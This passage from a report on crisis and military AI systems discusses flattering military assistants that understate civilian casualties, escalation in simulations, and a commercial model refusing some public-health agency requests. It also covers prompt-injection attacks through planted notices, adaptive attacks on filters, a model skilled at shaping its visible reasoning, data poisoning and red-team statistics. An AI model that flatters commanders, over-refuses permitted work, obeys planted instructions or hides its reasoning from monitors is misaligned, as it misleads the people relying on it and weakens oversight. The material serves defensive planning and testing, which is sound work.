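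This protection adds a processing step and reduces flexibility. It could also fail in the first days of a pandemic, because a new disease won't be on the list. The form therefore needs an "unknown illness" option that sends the original report to an analyst. An assistant that answers refugees' questions is harder to restrict in this way, because people ask about things that no form covers.

Finally, a person can approve important steps. If each approval takes two minutes, 40 a day take 80 minutes, but 400 a day take more than 13 hours. The service should therefore require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending a public alert or deleting a record. It can let the assistant raise a district's risk rating without approval but never lower it. This rule would have stopped the trader's attack if the district had started the day at medium, but it would also cause more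 false alarms. The person approving a step also has to see the original reports, because a successful attack may have altered the summary.

Software can do part of this checking. In July 2026, Anthropic reported tests of two filters, one that uses probes on incoming text and one that blocks dangerous actions. Together they cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 in a web browser from 31.5% to 0.08%, or one success in 1,290 attempts. In Anthropic's September tests, none of 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded with both filters on. But the testers had developed the September attacks on an older model, so an attacker who practised against the filters might do better. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that attackers who adapt to published defences can get past them.

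For the alert service, limiting permissions and separating the reports should come first, because both measures still work when the model is fooled. Filters and a well-trained model then reduce how often the model is fooled.

### Language models and the use of force

Prompt injection has no complete fix, which is the first argument against using language models in decisions on the use of force. David C, writing about software in general, says a language model may be the wrong choice if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk. That risk is harder to tolerate for a missile strike, which can't be undone, than for a missed outbreak alert, which may still reach health officers by another route.

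Military assistants may also read text that the enemy wrote. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical system that ranks targets using intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts by nearby civilians. Anyone can write a post, and an army that knows the other side is intercepting its messages can send one meant for the other side's assistant.

Models can also fail without an attacker. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that an assistant might give commanders the answers they want, for instance by underestimating civilian casualties. They also cite research in which language models under time pressure tended to escalate simulated nuclear crises. This evidence comes from experiments, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen in war. But even rare failures matter at the speed of the Iran campaign. If Maven suggests 1,000 targets in a day, an error rate of 0.1% means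 one wrong target.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the usual safeguard, having a human make the final decision, still lets the system shape the choice, because the system selects and ranks the options. An officer can reject a bad target on the list but may never learn about a safer option that the model left out.

The argument for using these assistants is that military staff already have more information than they can read. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways' example, a target is about to move, and an analyst asks the assistant for options that use only aircraft already nearby. The assistant warns that the available weapon has a larger blast radius and updates the estimate of civilian harm. Without that help, a hurried officer might rely on the old estimate. Staff also make serious mistakes without AI, as they did when they left the outdated Minab record uncorrected.

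Rosen and Anderson-Samways want a named person accountable for each engagement, careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage, realistic testing, and training for operators, commanders and technical staff. They don't call for a ban. Careful review uses up much of the time the assistant saves, so an army that isn't willing to spend that time should approve fewer targets.

They also want systems to keep a readable record of the model's reasoning. This record would help investigators, but it is a weak safeguard during an operation. Dziemian and colleagues note that a manipulated model may invent a plausible explanation and that the full logs are often too long for people to check. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with fewer restrictions, was unusually good at controlling what its written reasoning contained. The company took this as weak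 evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Whether an assistant is reliable enough depends largely on its task. Translating intercepted messages seems defensible if a linguist checks the original before anyone acts on it. Searching for reasons not to strike, such as a website showing that there is a school at the target, also seems defensible because a false objection usually only causes a delay. But planted text could claim that the school closed years ago, so staff should never treat a lack of objections as permission to strike. Ranking targets from text that the enemy can write is much harder to defend, since one planted message could put a family's home on the list.

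## Keeping the service running when networks, data centres or suppliers fail

Analysts can't use an AI assistant they can't reach, even if it resists every planted instruction. Crisis systems lose service when someone attacks their networks, computers or power supply, and sometimes when a supplier leaves or a government forces it out. Service is also often lost without an attack. In CERT Santé's *Indicateur sur l'origine des incidents déclarés pour le mois de mars* (2026), a third of the incidents reported by French health organisations were not malicious. These included equipment faults, software bugs and lost telecom links. Operators therefore benefit most from a backup plan that works whatever the cause.

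### Floods, costly queries and jamming

The simplest denial-of-service attack floods a server with requests. If a server can answer 500 requests a second and receives 50,000, a real user has about a 1% chance of getting an answer on each try. Companies such as Cloudflare filter out much of this traffic before it reaches the server. An operator can also keep the public website separate from the channels that clinics and health officers use, so that an attack on the website doesn't stop them from receiving alerts.

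AI models are easier to overload than ordinary websites because each request takes much more computing. When requests arrive at random and vary in length, the average time from sending a request to getting the answer is roughly

*T* = 1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of requests the model can handle per minute and λ is the number that arrive. If the model can handle 10 a minute and 8 arrive, the average is half a minute. An attacker who adds 1.9 requests a minute raises it to 10 minutes. Filters that look for huge floods would not notice such a small increase.

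Attackers can also use up a model's computing budget. Suppose the outbreak-alert service pays a supplier one cent for an ordinary request and has a daily limit of $100, enough for 10,000 requests. If an attacker submits long documents that cost $1 each to process, 100 of them use up the budget and the service stops for the day. Without a limit, the service keeps running but the agency has to pay for the attacker's requests. The operator can cap the length of each document, give each user a separate allowance and reserve half the budget for analysts.

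Jamming drowns out a radio signal with noise. In a war it can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, or between a field worker's tablet and satellite internet. Tablets should store each record and send it when the connection returns. A second route, such as text messages over the mobile network, helps only if the jammer doesn't block it too.

Health officers may not notice that an alert service is down, because they also hear nothing when there is no outbreak. The service should therefore send them a short message every morning, even if there is nothing to report. An officer who doesn't receive it should phone the analysts.

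### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computers and storage in groups of data centres called regions. Each region has at least three availability zones, separate sites that are meant to back each other up. On 1 March 2026, at about 4:30 pm local time, objects struck a data centre in one of the three zones in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. According to the AWS notice quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*, the fire department then shut off the power, including the generators.

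The next day AWS confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the UAE and that another drone had landed close enough to a facility in Bahrain to damage it, as Chan reported in *Iran's revenge* (2026). The strikes damaged buildings and power supplies, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, according to Haranas in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026).

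The strikes disabled two of the three UAE zones. Core services failed, including rented computers, file storage and databases (Christian, 2026, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*). Three large banks, two payment companies and Careem, a ride-hailing and food-delivery app, had outages. None of these was a crisis system, but an outbreak service or aid register in the same zones would have depended on the same computers and storage.

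Recovery was slow, and some of it never happened:

- **2 March:** Customers should restore their systems from remote backups in another region, ideally in Europe, according to Red Hat's *AWS Outage* (2026).
- **17 March:** The second UAE zone had still not fully recovered, and AWS was limiting the use of storage, according to Securiti's *Major Service Disruption* (2026).
- **April:** A second zone in Bahrain failed, which took the whole region offline.
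- **30 April:** AWS said that neither region could support customers' applications, as reported in Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026).
- **6 May:** Customers of the database company MongoDB could not run, move, back up or restore anything in Bahrain, according to MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026).
- **15 September:** AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones.

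That last announcement came 198 days after the first strike. AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026). Most customers had already moved elsewhere by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. Anyone whose only copies were in Bahrain lost them, however many zones they had used there.

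### Why a second zone wasn't enough

Zones protect well against a fire or power cut at one site. Suppose each of three zones is down 1% of the time and they fail independently. The chance that two or more are down at once is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

or about 2.6 hours a year. Now add a single cause, such as an air raid, that has a 0.5% chance of having two zones down at any given time. The total becomes about 0.53%, or 46 hours a year. The shared cause adds nearly seventeen times the original risk.

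Reducing each zone's downtime to 0.5% would only cut the total from 46 hours to about 44. Adding a second region with the same risk would help far more, because if the regions failed independently, both would be down at the same time for only about 15 minutes a year. These numbers are invented, and nobody can calculate the chance of an air raid with much confidence. But even a rough guess at the shared risk is better than leaving it out, which assumes it is zero.

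Chan reports that AWS zones in a region lie within 100 kilometres of each other so that data can travel between them quickly. This also means that one attack could hit more than one zone. The UAE and Bahrain regions are much further apart, but the same war damaged both. An agency that ran a service in the UAE and kept its only backup in Bahrain could have lost both copies.

Plans that relied on zones could also run short of spare capacity. If three zones each run at 60% of capacity and one fails, the other two can take over its work by running at 90%. If two fail, the last one would need to run at 180%. Mike Chapple of the University of Notre Dame told Chan that Amazon had arranged its services so that losing one data centre would matter little, but losing several could leave too little capacity for all the work.

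Customers also needed AWS's own tools to move their data out. Red Hat reported on 3 March that the AWS management console, the website where customers control their systems, was working again, but most of the services behind it were still down. AWS gave priority to the tools for copying data out, according to ThaiCERT's *Drone Attacks on AWS Data Centers in the Middle East* (2026). An operator that already has a copy abroad doesn't have to wait for those tools.

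Some customers weren't allowed to keep a copy abroad. Christian explains that government agencies, banks and health care providers often have to store their data in their own country. They could either move it illegally or wait for local data centres to recover. These rules exist partly to stop foreign governments from getting the data, which is a serious concern for a register of refugees. A possible compromise is to store an encrypted copy abroad and keep the key at home, with a second key in an embassy in case the first is destroyed. Lawyers have to approve this before a crisis, because the law may treat even encrypted records as exported data.

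### Ransomware in Ireland and Lazio

On 14 May 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, criminals encrypted many computers at the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health services. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), the official review, traces the attack to a malicious spreadsheet that a staff member had opened eight weeks earlier. The attackers then moved easily through a network that was mostly not divided into segments.

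The HSE contained the attack by switching off all its computer systems, including those the ransomware hadn't reached. The Red Cross also took its servers offline after its breach. HSE staff lost access to patient records, email and networked phones, and had to use mobile phones, fax and pen and paper. Radiotherapy stopped at five centres, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022). The technology news site The Stack reports that 31 of the country's 54 acute hospitals cancelled services.

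After the attack, hospitals could still take X-rays, but staff couldn't see earlier images or share new ones because the national imaging system was offline. The accounts of the attack don't mention any AI, but a diagnostic model that compared new scans with old ones would have been useless without that system, even if the model's own computer was undamaged.

The HSE refused to pay a ransom of almost $20 million, but six days after the attack the criminals posted a link to the decryption key anyway. Even with the key, the HSE had decrypted only 47% of its servers a month after the attack. It needed 130 days to recover all its servers and about 99% of its applications. PwC thinks that without the key, the HSE would probably have taken much longer to recover and lost a lot of data, because it copied its backups to offline tape only periodically.

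PwC also found that the recovery teams couldn't restore the most urgent clinical systems first because they had no list ranking them. Writing such a list takes perhaps a few days of meetings, which makes it one of the easiest precautions to take.

The HSE spent €51 million on dealing with the attack in 2021, and first estimated that carrying out PwC's recommendations would cost almost €657 million over seven years. These figures don't show that accepting an occasional attack would be cheaper. The €51 million excludes the independently run hospitals' costs, much of the staff time and any amount for delayed treatment, while the €657 million would also pay for improvements that the health service needed anyway.

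Ireland's COVID-19 vaccination system, which ran in the cloud, escaped the attack. PwC notes that the harm could have been greater if the attackers had encrypted cloud systems too. In Lazio, the region around Rome, a ransomware attack on 1 August 2021 took down the website for booking COVID-19 vaccinations. People who already had appointments could still be vaccinated, and the region recovered a backup and reopened bookings within a week.

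An outage like Lazio's can also cause errors in any AI model that uses the system's data. New bookings would have fallen to zero in the data, and a model that uses them to forecast vaccine demand might have sent the doses elsewhere. Software should therefore record "no data" differently from "no bookings", and the model should keep using the last reliable figures until new ones arrive.

Cloud storage protected Ireland's vaccination data from ransomware on hospital networks, but it did not protect data in Bahrain from drone attacks. An agency is safest with copies that don't share a weakness, such as one in a distant cloud region and one on a disconnected disk in its own office.

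### Blood freezers in France

In early November 2026, attackers remotely took over supermarket fridges and freezers in several European countries, spoiling tonnes of food, according to CBS News' *Blood banks hit by cyberattack in France days after European freezer hacks* (2026). On 2 November, an attack reached the French blood service, EFS, through a company that supplied its refrigeration equipment. EFS (2026) reports that the attack changed the settings of cold rooms at three of its sites. Pujol (2026), in *Après les supermarchés, les pirates des frigos s'attaquent aux réserves de sang*, cites a newspaper report that the target temperature rose from −30 °C to 110 °C.

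The blood service's own monitoring and alarm systems detected the problem quickly. Staff regained control of some of the equipment, shut down the rest and moved the plasma to other cold stores. EFS lost no blood products and kept collecting and distributing blood.

The attack did not involve AI, but it shows the value of an alarm that doesn't depend on the system it monitors. If the blood service had relied on the supplier's software to report temperatures, an attacker might have been able to falsify those as well. An AI system needs a similar check. For example, a separate computer could send the alert service a test report every hour and phone the duty analyst if no alert came back. The alarm would have been much less useful if EFS had not had somewhere else to put the plasma.

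### Losing a supplier

Many crisis systems now rely on a language model run by one company, which sets the terms of use. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk to national security. That label lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts.

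The US government told defence contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A contractor that had used Claude in software for a field hospital would have had to switch models because of a dispute it had no part in. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the Department of War still required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, presumably because the department could not replace the model immediately.

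The government argued that no supplier should have a veto over lawful military operations. It also said it could not trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models, because of the company's hostility in the press. The worry is reasonable in general, since an army can't easily inspect a language model for hidden changes and might discover a problem only during an operation.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. It said the government was punishing it for its views. The company could not technically enforce its restrictions or directly see how the military used its models. It had repeatedly offered to help the department change suppliers.

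The courts have reached different conclusions under different laws. On 27 August 2026, the California court ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech. It found that Anthropic had no backdoor into the deployed models, and noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, reasoning that weighing the risks of new technology was the defence secretary's job. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November.

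Whoever wins, the dispute shows that an operator can lose its model for reasons unrelated to how well the model works. A supplier might fail to support an operation it dislikes, as the government argues, or a government might remove a supplier that has done nothing wrong, as Anthropic argues. The department had other companies to turn to, as Hegseth pointed out, but an aid agency with one part-time programmer would find switching much harder.

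A supplier's model can also refuse some requests while the rest of the service keeps working. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem, and a court found no sign that the agency thought the limits were malicious or even negligent. But an agency waiting for a fix during an epidemic could lose days. Before depending on a model, a health agency should test it with realistic questions about dangerous diseases and agree on whom to call if it refuses to answer.

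A second supplier helps only if it doesn't rely on the same underlying systems as the first. An agency might buy an alert tool from one company and a translation tool from another, then discover that both use the same model. It should ask each company which model and cloud its product runs on. It should also keep its instructions, test cases and records in a form that any model can use. Its contracts should include a notice period, though that won't help if a government orders an immediate stop.

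### Four fallback modes

A fallback mode is a simpler way of working, planned for when the main system is lost or staff no longer trust it. The table lists four fallback modes for the outbreak-alert service, from the most capable to the simplest. The times are suggestions that an operator should adjust.

| Fallback mode | Switch when | Keep ready | Practise | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another region | The main region hasn't responded for 15 minutes | Hourly copies of the database, model and settings | Run the whole service there for a day every three months | Pause new entries, copy the new records back, then move everyone at once |
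| Smaller local model | The internet or the model's supplier has been unavailable for an hour | A laptop with the model and the last 90 days of reports, without patients' names | Use it for one shift a month | Run the main model on every report that the smaller one discarded |
| Fixed rules | The local model fails, or staff suspect tampering | A list of danger signs and a case limit for each clinic | Apply the rules to last week's reports and compare the alerts | Run the main model on all the reports from the outage |
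| Paper | There is no power, or no computer that staff trust | Printed forms, phone numbers, maps and each clinic's usual case count | Hold a half-day drill twice a year | Type in the forms, with a second person checking them |

The right fallback depends on what has failed, so staff shouldn't always work down the list in order. Switching to another region helps after a strike on a data centre, but not if the model's supplier has withdrawn everywhere. It may not help against ransomware either, because automatic copying can overwrite the second region's good files with encrypted ones, and an attacker who controls a shared administrator account can attack both regions. The second region therefore needs its own administrator account, and the operator may have to restore one of the older copies that no administrator can change.

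A backup in another cloud region can be inexpensive if the operator stores only data there and rents computers when needed. But many other customers may need those computers on the same day. Justin Copie, who runs a technology company that works with AWS, told Haranas that computing capacity is already scarce. Reserving a small amount of capacity in advance costs more but makes the switch much more likely to work.

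The operator also has to decide how much recent data loss it can accept. If the service handles 650 reports a day, arriving evenly, a nightly copy could be missing up to 650 when the main region fails, and an hourly copy up to about 27. During the switch, only one region should accept new entries. Otherwise analysts could update the same case differently in each region, and someone would have to reconcile the two versions by hand.

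**A smaller local model** keeps working without the internet or a supplier, but it usually makes more mistakes. Suppose the main model passes 100 reports a day to the analysts, including 19 of the 20 that matter. A smaller model might include only 16 of those 20 among its 100. If the analysts can read 200 reports a day for a few days, they may find most of the four it missed.

The local model may also be easier to manipulate, since freely downloadable models have generally resisted prompt injection less well than the best commercial ones. An attacker could flood the main service with traffic so that the weaker model reads a planted notice. The assistant should have fewer permissions than usual while it runs on the local model. For instance, it could suggest alerts, but an analyst would have to send them.

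**Fixed rules** are less flexible than a model but easy to check. They can include the earlier rule that sends any report of black sores to an analyst. Another rule could flag a clinic whose weekly count is well above normal. If cases occur independently and a clinic usually reports *m* a week, ordinary variation has a standard deviation of about √*m*, so the limit could be

*m* + 3 × √*m*

For a clinic that averages 11 cases a week, the limit is about 21. Chance alone would push the count above it in about 0.2% of weeks, so 300 such clinics would average less than one false alarm a week, which an analyst can settle by phone. Real counts vary more because infections come in clusters, so the operator should test the limit on old data. Like the assistant's form, the rules need an "unusual" option for diseases that aren't on the list.

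**Paper records** work without computers. PwC found that the parts of Ireland's health service that relied on them were arguably the best equipped to keep treating patients. PwC took this mainly as evidence that the service needed to modernise, which is fair, since paper is slow and hard to share. But once the service modernises, staff will no longer practise using paper every day, so they will need drills instead.

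Irish staff also lost the automatic prompts to fill in required information, and the state auditor thinks some information may have gone unrecorded as a result. A good paper form has a box for each required item. Numbering the forms makes it easy to see if one is missing.

Typing in paper forms after an outage takes longer than many managers expect. If clinics fill in 200 forms a day for ten days and each takes four minutes to enter and check, the backlog takes 133 hours, or about 17 working days for one person. Staff must enter the date when each patient fell ill or visited the clinic. If the software used the entry date instead, 2,000 old cases would look like a sudden epidemic, and the alert service would raise a false alarm soon after it restarted.

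Ireland's hospitals first restored internal systems without internet access, then allowed specific internet traffic, and finally resumed normal use. Security specialists had to check the systems of any hospital with signs of intrusion before it could reconnect to the national network. The alert service could return in the same way, first scoring old reports, then receiving new ones, and only then sending alerts automatically.

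Military systems need different fallback modes from outbreak services. An outbreak service should keep sending alerts even when its tools are poor, because missing an outbreak is usually worse than a false alarm. But a strike can't be undone, so if the software that checks targets for schools and hospitals is down, staff should postpone the strike or do the same checks by hand, even if that means approving far fewer targets. For the same reason, a drone that can no longer identify its target should break off the attack.

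### Rehearsing the switch

A written plan can fail for simple reasons, such as a phone list stored on the server that is down. Staff should therefore practise with the main system disconnected. During the exercise, an organiser can add a few made-up outbreak reports, keeping a clear record of which ones they are, and measure how long a correct alert takes to reach a health officer. The officers need to know about the exercise so that nobody starts a real response.

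Someone on duty must have the authority to switch at any hour. The HSE received the first reports of encrypted systems at 2:50 in the morning. If the duty analyst has to wait for a director's approval at that hour, the switch is unlikely to happen within the 15-minute limit in the table. A fixed limit is also better than early estimates of how long an outage will last. PwC found that the Irish attack had a far greater and longer effect than the HSE first expected.

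Managers should also settle the legal and practical details in advance. On 21 May, a week after the attack, Irish doctors, nurses and midwives received legal cover for working under these conditions. An aid worker deciding who gets food without the usual identity check will also want to know beforehand that the agency will stand by a reasonable decision.

Rehearsal takes time away from other work, but the earlier worked ranking suggests it can be worthwhile. In that example, the alert service lost an expected 1.4 days a year to 14-day ransomware outages. Suppose trained staff using fixed rules and phone calls could find 60% of the outbreaks that the full service would find. A 14-day outage would then do as much harm as 5.6 days with no service, and the expected loss would fall to 0.56 days a year. Training would save slightly less time than the better backups in the same example, but it would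 also help after an air strike, a power cut or the loss of a supplier.

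## Testing a system before use and detecting attacks during use

Staff can switch to a fallback mode only if they know something is wrong. An outage is obvious, but a manipulated model keeps giving answers that look normal. Operators therefore need to test their system by attacking it themselves before they rely on it, and monitor it for signs of attack once it is running.

A red team is a group of people that an operator asks to attack a system to find its weaknesses. Ordinary testing cannot replace this. *White paper* (2026), which looks at how armed forces could adopt civilian research, argues that testing a model only under normal conditions gives no evidence of how it will behave when an adversary is present.

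### A test plan for the outbreak-alert service

Suppose the operator of the outbreak-alert service wants to test its language-model assistant. The operator bases the test plan on the threat model, in which the cattle trader wants analysts to overlook anthrax and can publish on websites that the service reads, but can't log in. The threat model defines what the red team may do and what counts as success. An attack succeeds if no correct alert reaches a health officer within a day, whether or not the model wrote anything strange.

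The test should cover the whole service, including the two analysts. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that most AI red teams look for flaws in a single model and overlook how models, users and surroundings affect one another. A planted notice might fool the assistant, but the attack could still fail because an analyst remembers a phone call from the clinic contradicting it. The assistant might also rate a district correctly, only for a tired analyst to dismiss the rating.

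*AI Integrity* (2026) recommends government-led red team exercises at AI companies and advises attacking a replica instead of the live system. It warns that specialists in breaking into networks usually know little about attacking models, while machine-learning specialists may lack the skills of a state's hackers. A small agency could hire one security tester and pair them with a former analyst who knows what a believable clinic report looks like.

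The red team also needs time to study the defences and try again. NIST points out that real attackers tailor their methods to each target, so security tests have to keep changing. Claude Opus 5, for example, did far worse against the stronger version of Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. *AI Integrity* suggests giving the red team full access and plenty of time in the early rounds, then removing these advantages one by one. If an attack stops working when the team loses access to the model's instructions, the operator learns that those instructions are worth protecting.

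As with patches on vehicles, the test needs a harmless control. Here it could be a market notice of the same length without the hidden instruction. Suppose the red team runs 60 invented outbreaks with the harmless notice and 60 with the attack. The service misses 3 of the first group (5%) and 9 of the second (15%). The uncertainty in the difference is

√( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* )

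where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates and *n* is the number of trials in each group. This comes to about 5.4 percentage points, and doubling it gives a rough 95% margin of 11 points. The attack appears to cause 10 extra misses per hundred outbreaks, but the true figure could be anywhere from zero to about 21. With 240 trials in each group and the same miss rates, the margin would shrink to about 5 points.

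The operator should write down the pass mark before anyone sees the results, for example that the attack must add no more than 5 percentage points to the miss rate. Otherwise, a manager who has promised a launch date may accept 8. The operator should also choose the measure in advance. If a poor system has a 5% chance of passing any one measure by luck, and the team tries 20 unrelated measures, the system has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of passing at least one.

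For drones and vehicles, software can search a simulator for combinations of weather, damaged sensors and altered images that make the system fail. According to *White paper*, this should be far cheaper than finding the same failures in the field, though the paper lists jamming and false navigation signals as future work. Buyers should also ask how a supplier tested its defences. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) found that developers had tested most defences for drone vision on fixed image collections and in controlled laboratories, which gives little evidence of how well they work with a moving camera in bad light.

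### What a clean result proves

Suppose the red team makes 60 independent attempts and none succeeds. By the same formula as for the printed decals, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

so the result doesn't rule out an attack that works almost one time in twenty. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials. To bring the bound down to 1%, the red team would need about 300 attempts without a success. A single success in 60 raises the bound to about 7.7%.

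As with the decal photographs, similar attempts provide less evidence than independent ones. If the team tried ten wordings in each of six outbreak scenarios, and the scenario largely decides the outcome, it has closer to six independent trials than 60, and the bound for six is 39%. Testing 60 different scenarios once each is better than testing a few scenarios many times.

Running more trials doesn't cover attacks that the red team didn't think of, and some attacks are hard to rehearse. *AI Integrity* says it is unclear how a red team could test the poisoning of a large model's original training data. An agency that buys such a model has to rely partly on the supplier and partly on checks that would limit the damage from a hidden backdoor.

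### DARPA's SABER programme

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) aims to build a red team to test military AI under attack, with tools and methods that other military testers can copy. DARPA argues that most earlier experiments gave the attacker perfect control of the inputs and full access to the model. They therefore indicate the most that an attack could achieve, but not how close a real attacker would come.

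SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, an army officer, said in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that nobody had fully explored how an adversary might combine different kinds of attack. SABER's red team can use printed objects, attacks on models, hacking and electronic warfare, such as interfering with a sensor by radio. It will attack two kinds of machine:

| | Ground vehicle | Drone with rotors |
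|---|---|---|
| Programme months | 5–13 | 14–22 |
| Likely sensors | Ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite positioning, radar, lidar (which measures distance with a laser) | Ordinary camera, possibly a thermal one |
| Red team's goal | Reduce the vehicle's average speed towards its destination | Make reconnaissance or strike missions fail |

The first four of the 24 months are for preparation and the last two are for writing up. Each exercise contains four experiments, each lasting a week, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the first experiment, the red team uses only existing tools, which gives a baseline for the later ones.

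DARPA's public documents don't name the ground vehicle. In DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), one bidder assumed that it would be RACER, DARPA's self-driving off-road vehicle, and DARPA didn't correct this in its reply. DARPA has since held RACER's final experiment, at a desert training centre in California. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA’s RACER Program Crosses Finish Line*, the vehicle's software becomes more cautious when something looks unusual, such as an awkwardly parked car. If RACER is the test vehicle, the red team could succeed with anything odd enough to slow it down, without having to make the software mistake a rock for a road.

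Inside Unmanned Systems reports that developers can adapt RACER's model to new terrain in about a day, compared with weeks for earlier vehicles. This helps a unit that has just moved, but it leaves little time to check the new training data. SABER also plans to test poisoned data, although DARPA told bidders that it couldn't guarantee the vehicle's developers would train on that data.

Attackers can target other parts of an AI system besides its model. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) lists eight ways to attack a system, including changing the surroundings where developers collect training images, interfering with sensors, altering the database and placing a patch in view of the camera. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that earlier work had focused too much on the model (*DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*). SABER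 counts hacking a vehicle to alter its model as an attack, but not hacking its steering directly, because that would test ordinary computer security.

DARPA's original plan gave the red team no passwords, no copy of the model and no preinstalled backdoors, so the team would have to gain access on its own. DARPA then told bidders that the exercises would compare white-box, gray-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access. It didn't define hidden-box access, but a bidder called it "no box", so the attackers presumably can't even see the model's outputs. Comparing the four should show how much an army gains by keeping its model secret.

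#### How SABER keeps score

DARPA scores the red team with a formula that rewards attacks for being damaging, quick and cheap:

effectiveness = 1 / (θ_P × *P* + θ_T × *T* + θ_C × *C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1. The three weights θ add up to 1. DARPA wants the score to rise to 10%, then 20%, then 40% above the baseline during each exercise.

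Suppose an attack halves the vehicle's speed, so *P* is 0.5, while *T* is 0.4 and *C* is 0.6. With equal weights, the score is 2. The red team could raise it to 2.8, meeting the 40% target, by cutting the sum of *T* and *C* from 1.0 to about 0.57 without slowing the vehicle further. Commanders deciding whether to trust the vehicle should therefore ask for *P* on its own. Bastian's slides describe the inverse of the score as a proxy for security risk, but the inverse falls as attacks get better, so commanders should be careful with them too.

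SABER will measure how attacks affect a human supervisor's decisions as well as the machine, which is an advantage over most laboratory tests. But it excludes generative AI, so it will provide little evidence about language-model assistants. It also doesn't fund defences, though the red team will share what it learns with the developers.

DARPA expected to start in early November 2025, which would have put the ground exercise between March and November 2026. The actual dates may be later, because Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February, and Kitware (2026), a software company that will develop physical attacks, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. There seem to be no published test results, but this doesn't indicate whether the attacks succeeded,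 because participants in the exercises need security clearance and DARPA has to approve anything they publish.

### Whether attacks on AI are still only theoretical

In 2026, a criminal planted instructions in an AI vendor's testing system and made it disclose real credentials. The premise of DARPA's *SABER*, that attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", is therefore no longer true of AI in general. However, the vendor's system was a language model, and SABER is about machines that recognise objects on a battlefield.

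There have been many attempts to mislead weapons on the battlefield. Besides striping trucks and laying tyres on bombers, Russia has painted outlines of submarines and aircraft at its bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete, according to RFE/RL. TWZ reports that Russia also painted shading on warships in Crimea to break up their silhouettes. Neither report measures how often these tactics made weapons miss.

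Ukrainian statements don't settle the matter either. Mykola Kolesnyk dismissed the stripes in a broadcast on 3 June 2026, quoted by UNITED24 Media, but this was within days of the first widely shared photographs, which left little time to collect evidence. He also said that drones could still hit the trucks, whereas TWZ suggests that the paint is meant to stop drones from noticing them during the search. A spokesman for Brave1 told RFE/RL that Russia kept testing new camouflage and Ukraine kept adapting, but wouldn't discuss specifics. Ukraine's adaptation suggests that the camouflage has some effect, though it may only be a precaution.

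DARPA's premise therefore seems to be true only in a narrower form. Nobody has published a measured, successful attack on a military vision model in combat. Armed forces may well have unpublished evidence. Schuyler Moore, then of US Central Command, called the tyres a "classic unclassified example", which hints at classified ones. Operators should still test their systems, even without public proof of such an attack.

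### Watching a system in use

Testing ends when a system goes into service, but attackers can keep trying. Operators can monitor the model's inputs, its outputs, and what later turns out to be true.

Operators of the alert service can monitor its inputs by counting reports from each source and checking for unusual wording or images. They can monitor its outputs by tracking how many reports the model scores high and how often a second model disagrees. Outcomes such as laboratory results or hospital admissions are the best evidence because they don't depend on the model, but they may arrive weeks later or not at all. For example, a drone unit can inspect the trucks it hit but usually can't count those it failed to notice.

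A small attack can go unnoticed in daily totals. Suppose the service receives 650 reports a day and normally scores 65 of them high, with a standard deviation of about 7.6 from random variation. If an attacker hid 10 of those high-scoring reports, the count would fall to 55, but a count that low or lower also occurs by chance about one day in nine. Counting by district would make the drop easier to see. But with 50 districts and a 1% daily chance of a false alarm in each, the operator would get a false alarm about every two days.

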